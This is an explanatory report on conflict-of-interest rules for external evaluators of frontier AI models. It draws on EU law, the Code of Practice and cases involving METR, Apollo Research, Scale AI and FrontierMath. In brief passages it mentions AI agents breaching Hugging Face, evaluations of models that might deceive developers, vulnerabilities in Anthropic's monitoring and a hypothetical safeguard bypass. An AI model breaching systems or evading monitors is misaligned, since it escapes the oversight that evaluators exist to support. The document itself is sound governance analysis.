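# Conflict-of-interest rules for external evaluators of AI systems

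## What external evaluators do and what counts as a conflict of interest

External evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI company that test or assess its models. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for weaknesses in the protections meant to prevent misuse of those abilities. Governments hire them, and so do AI providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the market. Evaluators' findings can affect whether a model goes on sale and whether a regulator steps in, so people who rely on the findings need some reason to think the evaluators reported what they saw.

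An external evaluator's findings are harder to believe when the evaluator also earns money from the AI provider or needs its permission to test the next model. Either tie is a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that could bias someone's judgement. These conflicts are common in AI testing because few firms can test the most capable models, and AI providers are their natural customers.

### What an external evaluation involves

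*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirical work that establishes what a model can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. Capability tests measure, for example, whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do what its provider has tried to prevent. A review of safeguards covers the protections around the model, such as filters on its answers, monitoring of accounts and security against theft of the model itself.

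*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim by the company is true. It uses "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. In everyday use, people call all three evaluation or testing, and an evaluator can easily be contracted for one and deliver another.

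How much an evaluator can find out depends heavily on access. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only public access to models, while a select few got early or privileged access. Most assessments covered a system at a single point in time, and providers often updated their systems without giving evaluators another look. For conflict rules, this means that access is itself a thing of value, which an AI provider can grant or withhold much as it can a fee.

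AI providers also test their own models, with far better access than outsiders get. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on this internal testing. A company may fail to anticipate how its system could do harm in the outside world, especially if its staff have fallen into groupthink. It also has reasons to prefer a favourable result, because it is racing competitors to market while deciding whether the product is too risky to release, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. The researchers compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, where commercial pressure and too much self-certification contributed to disaster.

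There is some direct evidence that external evaluation helps. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. It is unclear whether the companies had missed those problems because of bias or because their own testing was limited. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so part of the case for more external evaluation comes from people who would supply it.

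The public depends on external evaluators to examine private material about AI systems and report their conclusions. Publishing everything is not a realistic alternative, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and most readers could not interpret them. The closer an evaluator gets to the AI provider, the more it can see and the more it has to lose by falling out with the company.

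### Who hires the evaluator and who pays

A public authority can hire the evaluator, usually through a tender, and pay with public money. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, did this when it put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender. Governments can also test in-house, as the British and American institutes do, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and keep enough expertise to rely on that alone. They favour having private organisations do most of the assessing while public authorities set the standards, accredit the assessors and punish negligence.

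The European Union's *Financial rules applicable to the general budget of the Union* (2024), also known as Regulation 2024/2509, bars the Commission from contracting out tasks that involve public authority and discretionary judgement. A hired firm can run the tests and write up the results, but officials must decide for themselves whether the AI provider has broken the law. How much protection this gives is debatable, because an official who cannot rerun the experiments will rely on the report.

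More commonly, an AI provider hires the evaluator or invites it in without paying. The provider chooses whom to work with and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off, confidential contracts and say that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and whether it is published. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company, because it needs the company's goodwill to get access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which AI providers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses this arrangement.

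Finally, a law can bring in the evaluator. It can order companies to undergo audits at their own expense, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms, though the company typically still picks the auditor. A law can instead let a regulator appoint the experts. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission that power for general-purpose models, including for investigating models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, whose providers have extra safety duties. The regulator can pay the experts itself or, where the law allows, recover the cost from the company.

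These arrangements draw on the same small pool of firms. An evaluator that worked for an AI provider last year may bid this year to test the same provider's model for a regulator, and its experience with that model is what makes its bid attractive. Most hard conflict cases in this field arise from this situation.

### Conflict of interest as a condition

In a hypothetical case, a regulator hires a firm called Larkfield to test the newest model from an AI provider called Orrin. Larkfield also sells red-teaming to Orrin under a separate contract worth €3 million a year, about 40% of Larkfield's income. Larkfield has a conflict of interest because it owes the regulator a candid judgement and has a strong reason to keep Orrin happy. The term describes the firm's position, so it applies even if Larkfield's staff have done nothing wrong and would report a dangerous model regardless of the consequences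 for themselves.

Professional ethics codes outside AI treat conflicts the same way. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Issues in Ethics* advises members that a conflict can exist before any influence or compromise has occurred, and that the appearance of potential for compromised judgement is enough. This approach is practical because a buyer can establish that a contract between Larkfield and Orrin exists, but can rarely establish what a tester was thinking. It also lets the buyer act before the tests begin and lets an honest firm disclose a tie without admitting wrongdoing.

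Practitioners usually sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived ones. Larkfield has an actual conflict because its interest in having Orrin as a client conflicts with the task it is doing now. A potential conflict is an existing tie that a foreseeable change would bring into conflict with the evaluator's duty. Larkfield would have one if the regulator had asked it to test only another company's model, under a contract that might later extend to Orrin's. A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect, whether or not the evaluator has a competing interest. If Larkfield had no contract with Orrin, but its director had left Orrin six years ago and sold all her shares, she may have no stake in the result, but a newspaper could still fairly ask about her past there.

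An "actual" conflict of interest is one in which the competing interest already exists, whether or not it has biased the results. The boundary between actual and potential conflicts is less firm than it looks, because a conflict is already a kind of risk, which makes a potential conflict a risk of a risk. Some codes, including ASHA's guidance, avoid this difficulty by counting an apparent potential for compromise as a conflict, but this makes the definition broad. AI testing is a small field, and a rule that disqualified evaluators for every apparent tie would remove most of the experienced ones. A workable rule therefore has to grade conflicts as well as identify them.

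### The bidder's interests and the buyer's staff

For contracts paid from its own budget, the European Union has a separate legal term for Larkfield's position, "professional conflicting interests". A firm has them when its "previous or ongoing professional activities" affect, or risk affecting, its capacity to perform a contract independently, impartially and objectively. The definition was not written specifically for AI, and the European Union Agency for Railways uses the same wording in the glossary of *Professional conflicting interests*.

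The definition covers past work as well as current work and sets no cut-off date, so the buyer must judge how far back to look. A risk is enough, and nobody has to show that the firm's work has suffered. The test also depends on the particular contract, so Larkfield's work for Orrin is a problem if the regulator wants Orrin's model tested, but probably not if it wants a training course for its staff. On its plain wording, though, the definition concerns what the firm does. Orrin's owning shares in Larkfield would not obviously be one of Larkfield's "professional activities", so a careful buyer would ask about ownership separately.

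The regulation's preamble gives two examples: a company should not evaluate a project in which it took part, and an auditor should not audit accounts it has already certified. In both, the evaluator would be judging its own work. The AI equivalent is a firm that helped design a model's safeguards and then bids to test them. Larkfield would instead be judging a customer, but the definition covers both kinds of conflict.

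EU budget law uses the phrase "conflict of interests" more narrowly, only for people on the public side who plan, spend, control or audit the money. Under Article 61 of the regulation, such a person has a conflict when family, emotional life, political or national affinity, economic interest or any other personal interest compromises the impartial exercise of their functions. If the official who scores the bids for the testing contract is married to Larkfield's head of sales, that is a conflict of interests. Larkfield's contract with Orrin is instead a professional conflicting interest. The same tender can involve both, and everyday English would call both a conflict of interest.

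The two conflicts need different checks, partly because they do damage at different stages. A conflicted official can distort the choice of contractor, while a conflicted contractor can distort test results for months after a fair award. Taking the official off the file would not reduce Larkfield's dependence on Orrin, and a thorough inquiry into Larkfield's customers would not reveal the marriage.

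Another difference is that the buyer employs the official, and Article 61 relies on this. A staff member at risk of a conflict must refer the matter to the responsible superior, who confirms in writing whether a conflict exists. If it does, the staff member must stop all activity in the matter, and a colleague takes over so that the tender can continue. Larkfield, by contrast, is an outside business, and the buyer cannot simply inspect its client list. The regulation therefore requires bidders to declare that they have no professional conflicting interests and to supply further information if the buyer asks. Where appropriate, the same duty applies to their subcontractors and to other firms whose resources they rely on. The buyer then assesses what it has learned. If it establishes a conflict, the regulation's preamble envisages that it will reject the bid, and there may be no equally skilled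 firm to take the bidder's place.

The rules also treat appearances differently for the public side and for bidders. Officials must deal with situations that "may objectively be perceived as a conflict of interests". The definition for bidders contains no such phrase, so a merely perceived conflict counts against a firm only if the buyer can explain why it creates a risk to the firm's performance. Which rules apply to a person depends on the job they are doing, not their profession. A university researcher who helps the Commission score bids falls under the rules for the public side, but would come under the rules for bidders when running tests as part of Larkfield's team.

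### From conflict to captured assessment

A captured assessment is an evaluation whose scope, findings or publication has come to serve the company assessed. A conflict of interest exists from the start and may or may not lead to capture. Evaluators with serious conflicts can produce sound work, and an evaluator can become captured without anyone offering or requesting a favour. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of structural capture, in which researchers who depend on industry resources feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access. Even an evaluator with no paying customers could feel this pressure. They use their framework to check whether evaluators can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work from one model release to the next, and attack a model in earnest without risking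 their access.

In Larkfield's case, the regulator might want to know whether Orrin's safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a biological weapon. Larkfield has only six weeks, so it tests Orrin's ordinary chat product and leaves out the version sold to software developers, which has fewer filters. Its testers get past the safeguards in nine of 50 determined attempts. The summary describes the safeguards as "robust against casual misuse", which is true, and the nine successes go into an annex. Orrin asks for publication to wait until it has fixed the weakness, and Larkfield supports the request. Larkfield could defend each decision on its merits, and a firm with no ties to Orrin might have made any one of them. But they all suit Orrin, whose contract with Larkfield comes up for renewal in the spring.

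The regulator cannot tell from the report alone whether Larkfield was lenient toward a customer or just short of time, and Larkfield's own staff might not know either.

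## How ties to an AI company can bias an evaluation

In Larkfield's case, the tie to Orrin could have affected the scope, the wording of the summary and the timing of publication. A tie can also affect how hard testers try and how they interpret their results. The report alone rarely reveals any of this, so an outsider who suspects bias usually has to start with the ties and work out what each would tempt an evaluator to do.

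### Fees and the hope of repeat work

The regulator would worry less about Larkfield's €3 million a year from Orrin if it were a one-off payment, because a firm that has already been paid has little reason to please its customer unless it hopes for another contract. The pressure to please first affects the scope of the evaluation and the wording of the summary, because the customer negotiates the scope and reads the summary. It can also lead testers to put in less effort. Getting a model's best performance takes better prompts, better tools and more attempts, so a team that stops early will report a score that is accurate for the tests it ran but understates what the model can do.

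In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline it, and never makes payment depend on the result. Apollo Research, which tests whether models might deceive or work against their developers, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome and generally asks for fair market value. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, since a company could easily use these to reward a helpful evaluator. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but a company that dislikes a report can still pay for it in full and hire someone else to evaluate its next model.

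Fees can bias the public record even if no evaluator changes its judgement to please a client. Suppose five honest firms test in different ways, and one tends to find less danger because it spends less time on each task. If an AI company tries all five and keeps the lenient one, the published results will understate the danger. An outsider might notice by tracking which evaluators a company stops using. Fees are harder to see. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published class the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not freely reveal its fee. That complicates any rule that caps fee dependence, the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one AI provider.

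### Shares, investors and donors

A tester who owns shares in Orrin stands to lose money if a bad report delays a release. This can bias the evaluation even if Orrin doesn't know about the shares. The temptation to favor Orrin is strongest when two readings of the same test are both defensible. Apollo Research takes anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see what Apollo's staff own.

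Donations from AI companies' employees also raise the question of bias. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents and reviews companies' risk reports, relies on donations and a small income from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies building the most capable models. In an earlier fundraising post, however, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR can evidently afford the stricter rule, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A smaller evaluator might struggle to refuse such donations.

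METR's ban on donations, as worded, covers AI company employees. A former employee or an outside investor with a large holding could still give, so an outsider checking for conflicts would need to know what donors own as well as who they are. Outsiders can trace some of this. The research group Epoch AI lists its funders and the amounts they gave, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, which is narrower than barring them from owning shares in those companies.

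Evaluators can also have their own investors. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from venture investors and set up a team to sell safety tools, giving priority to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. That group overlaps with the companies whose models Apollo evaluates, so its investors' returns may depend partly on Apollo staying on good terms with the companies it evaluates. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the firm and its funders and may put the mission first, and it will reserve a second if the board grows to six. Anyone can see who holds the reserved seat, but the other two directors can outvote that person.

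Scale AI sold training data to AI developers and also ranked their models on public leaderboards. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) to develop tests and evaluate models whose developers volunteered them. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said that it remained independent and that Meta would get no access to other customers' data. Google and OpenAI, both customers, reportedly cut back their work with Scale.

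Those customers seem to have worried mostly about confidentiality. But Scale could also have favoured Meta in its evaluations, or been hard on Meta's rivals, without falsifying a score, by choosing tasks that suited Meta's models. Outsiders could check for this by examining the choice of tasks and comparing Scale's rankings with other people's. No public evidence has emerged that Scale tilted its results, and Meta's lack of voting rights gave Scale some protection from direct orders. However, a declaration of independence signed in February would have been out of date by June.

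The prospect of being bought can also bias an evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of four outside assessors to work inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator in that position might want to keep the buyer interested, or its refusal might show that it values its independence. Mowshowitz thought the engagement looked a lot like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

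### Free credits and access to models

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does take in-kind support. It uses "significant free tokens", meaning model use that companies would normally charge for. Barnes wrote that several labs also gave METR free access for research when no evaluation was under way. METR discloses this support but does not count it as funding, whereas OpenAI lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation. A buyer who asks evaluators only about payments could therefore get an accurate answer that leaves out a valuable tie.

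Credits from an AI company mostly affect how much effort an evaluator puts in and what it chooses to study. A team with a small allowance attempts each task fewer times, and a team with free use of one model will tend to study that one. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but provider credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. A low score is hard to interpret unless the report gives the number of attempts and the budget per task, which let an outsider judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

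Access to unreleased models matters more to an evaluator than credits, because only the developer can provide it. METR was unusually frank about the effects of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR acknowledged that its reliance on strong working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and its own judgement calls. It let any company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its material. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

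A careful author might drop a weak or irrelevant claim from any report, but without the drafts, readers cannot tell whether the relationship influenced which claims METR judged to be weak or irrelevant. Allowing participants to leave without disclosure more clearly deprives readers of information. They see four participants and cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left after seeing where the inquiry was going. METR stands by its conclusions despite these considerations.

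Companies can also give an evaluator less access than it expected. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Early in December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the promised access and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither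 man publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

The dispute is some evidence against capture, since Apollo complained about a company it was working inside. It also shows that OpenAI decides what Apollo can examine. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, called the access "insufficient" and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could reach no conclusion. Such a report could be honest without helping the public understand OpenAI's models.

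Evaluators learn a good deal from talking with a company's staff, and staff can stop talking to them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after suspecting them of leaking information to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also reports that the researchers dispute this and feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to close a channel for outside oversight. Whoever is right, their colleagues may say less to the next evaluator, and readers of the evaluator's report would not know that staff had held back.

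### Staff who move and evaluators who review their own work

Evaluators and AI providers recruit from the same pool. Barnes wrote that METR competes directly with the leading labs for staff. A tester who hopes for a job at Orrin has a reason to be agreeable in meetings and to let a doubtful point go. A tester who used to work at Orrin may accept former colleagues' explanations too readily, or may hold a grudge. In both cases, the bias is likely to affect how testers interpret evidence and how much effort they make. Outsiders can often find out where testers used to work, but not where they are applying.

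An evaluator that reviews its own earlier work may be protecting its reputation rather than its income. If Larkfield had advised Orrin on its filters, finding that the filters fail would also show that Larkfield gave poor advice. Larkfield might then steer the evaluation towards newer parts of the system, or describe the failure as unforeseeable.

Milder versions of this are common in AI testing. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside assessors, including METR, to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could make the models do, and it adopted some of their recommendations. An assessor who later judged that estimate would partly be judging its own advice. METR also helped originate the safety policies it now encounters in its work, by prototyping an approach in which developers scale safeguards to their models' measured abilities. Apollo Research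 sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). If a Watcher customer asked Apollo to check whether its monitoring would catch a deceptive model, Apollo would be testing its own product.

Earlier work with a company can give an evaluator a reason to be harsh rather than lenient. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. If anything, this gives METR an interest in showing that those vulnerabilities mattered. Public records of past engagements help outsiders see either kind of interest, but confidential consulting leaves no public record.

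### Who approves publication

Contract terms can bias what the public learns without affecting the tests. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let an assessor use its work for research and academic publication only if it first submits the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. But the quoted clause does not limit the grounds for refusal. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, which covers much of what a test before release produces. Outsiders cannot see the reports that the clause stopped, if there were any. Even if a company never refuses approval, assessors may write milder drafts because they know the company will read them first.

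Newer arrangements give evaluators more freedom. METR's pilot agreements for its early 2026 report gave the companies no right to approve the public report, but the companies still decided which of their non-public information it could contain. Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI still controls the evidence under these terms, but readers can more easily notice when it uses that control.

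METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how redaction can keep readers from checking an evaluator's judgment. In October 2025 METR (2025) had access to both the full and the redacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. The redactions mattered more in METR's review of 20 October 2026, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public readers can learn that METR had this doubt, but they cannot assess the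 examples behind it.

METR's next review, in November 2026, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Disclosing this is much better than letting readers assume they have the full case. But in its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR said that some of its non-public evidence came from other collaborations and that it had not assessed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

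METR's confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) described in February, covers relationships with labs and funding as well as technical information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with. This protects the companies and probably makes them more willing to share, but outsiders may learn of a tie only when a report comes out. In its conflict policy, METR promises that those reports will disclose any conflict it could not mitigate.

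### FrontierMath

FrontierMath combined several of these ties. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to measure how well AI models reason. OpenAI agreed to pay for 300 problems. It owned them and could see all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems or reveal that OpenAI was involved.

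Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, and Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's sponsorship the same day. It did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. In January 2025 *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that people working on the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder. By 21 January *Fortune* had covered the criticism in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

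Epoch AI accepted much of the complaint. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it set out the ownership and access terms and said that it had not communicated clearly enough. It also acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so the contract explains only its public silence. Epoch AI said separately that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

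Here the test itself may have been biased, because OpenAI had the answers. A developer could train a model on them. It could also use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate the score a little without the model seeing a solution. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions it had withheld. This is a good check, because a model that benefited from the known answers should do worse on these problems. However, OpenAI would receive the text of the 50 problems and could in principle have people solve them.

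When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it got a score of about 10%, compared with 25.2% in OpenAI's December test. The two figures are not directly comparable because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested. Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger testing setup or a different selection of problems. There was a serious undisclosed tie, but it is unclear whether it affected the score.

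### Exposure and proof

The other cases don't prove bias either. Meta's stake gave Scale AI an obvious incentive to favour Meta, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. METR's account of its early 2026 pilot comes closest to showing an effect, because METR says that its relationships influenced the process and its judgement calls. But nothing shows that the overall conclusion would have been different without them.

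To show that a tie changed a result, researchers would have to compare evaluators with and without the tie who tested the same model version with similar access. Drafts from before and after a company's comments would also help. Such evidence is scarce, and conflict rules apply without it, so they will sometimes exclude evaluators who would have reported honestly.

Some evidence points against such bias. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, and it was just as blunt in October. METR depended on Anthropic for access both times. A sceptic could reply that a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning when the reviewer still agrees that the risk is low, and that outsiders see only published reviews. Both points are fair, but they would apply to almost any published criticism, which makes the suspicion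 of capture very hard to refute.

### What close contact makes possible

Evaluators reasonably object that a fully detached tester would miss the most important facts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argued that September that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the breach, which arose much earlier in development, and concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major labs have the equipment and skill to run them.

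METR's November review best illustrates how access to a company can improve an evaluation. With deep access to Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Data from internal models ruled that out, and the result surprised METR's own team. An evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have been fully independent but quite possibly wrong about the pace.

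Evaluators have an interest in the argument that close ties to a provider improve evaluations, since it supports giving them more access and more work. The argument is also stronger for some ties than for others. Testing an unreleased model requires the provider's cooperation, and past work with a provider teaches an evaluator where to look. Fees are a less clear case, because they pay for skilled staff but need not come from the company under test. Shares in the provider, a standing job offer or a donation from its executives don't help an evaluator find anything out, so a rule against them would harm the evaluation much less than a rule against close contact.

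## Independence tests for evaluators hired by AI companies

A regulator that hires Larkfield can ask to see its customer list before signing. When Orrin hires Larkfield, it has little reason to question the firm's independence, because Orrin is the customer Larkfield depends on. Someone other than the buyer has to define independence and check for it. For the most capable models sold in Europe, the definition rests on the AI Act, a voluntary code that adds detail to the Act's general duties, and a scoring system that the AI Office is still developing. Evaluators have also written their own standard, which some have criticized as too lenient.

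### When an AI provider must use outsiders

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not mention external evaluators, and the Act's preamble allows either internal or independent external testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, nevertheless describes external evaluators as a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

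The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. Providers can rely on the Code until formal technical standards exist, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

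The Code lets a provider skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is "similarly safe" to one whose risks it has already found acceptable. Broadly, the new model must not outperform the older one on the relevant capability tests, and nothing known about its design should point to new dangers. The second is when the provider searched early and failed to find a qualified independent evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that uses this second exception must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

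To count as qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk it is testing for, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it receives. The Code also requires providers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. An evaluator can therefore meet every test of independence and still get too little time or information to find much.

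After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to a version with fewer safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. Complying with the Code therefore gives evaluators some of the in-kind support that a test of financial independence might count against them.

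These duties go further than the industry's own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member AI companies use outside assessors "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. A provider that answers incorrectly risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Providers should therefore expect to have to justify calling an evaluator independent.

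### The AI Office's scoring system

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations took part. The Office had selected 20 organisations after a public call, based on their experience in evaluating general-purpose models and the quality of their work on AI governance. These experts are probably best able to spot an unworkable criterion, but some work for organisations that the system would score.

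The proposal covers evaluators that AI providers hire under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) expressly excluded experts the Commission can appoint itself. A firm could therefore do well under the scoring system and still have to pass a separate check before working for the Commission.

The European Commission says evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". On an ordinary reading, managerial influence includes seats on the evaluator's board and the power to appoint its executives. Financial influence includes fees, grants and shares. Operational influence is harder to define, because a provider has to control who can enter its offices and use its unreleased models.

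OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors let it, in many cases, approve each member of the research teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI could defend approving team members as a security check, but the same power would let it keep out an unusually persistent tester. Choosing the interviewees is harder to justify on security grounds, because an assessor who has passed the check could talk to any employee under the same confidentiality terms.

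Participants in the July workshop responded positively overall but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the workshop and then in a written report, which it describes as its current view and may revise as AI evaluation develops. Providers can therefore use the report to anticipate what the Office will look for, but not as a settled rule.

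Scores can express degrees of dependence, which a pass-or-fail test cannot, but the method of combining them matters as much as the criteria. Suppose an evaluator can earn up to four marks each for expertise, financial independence and management independence. A brilliant firm that gets most of its income from the provider might receive 4, 1 and 4, while a competent firm with modest ties might receive 3, 3 and 3. Both total nine, although the brilliant firm has a much stronger reason to hold back bad news. A minimum mark for each criterion would prevent expertise from making up for financial dependence. But someone would then have to decide what share of income earns one mark rather than two, which brings back the fixed limit that scoring seemed to avoid.

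### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The United States has no equivalent of the Code. At a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators still had no uniform rules and faced an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

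AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a common rule. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the forum in December 2025. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay must not depend on its results, and the AI provider must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and complete a checklist.

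SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has described how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses funding for others, and it discloses which it did in its public reports. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. AI developers see a report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

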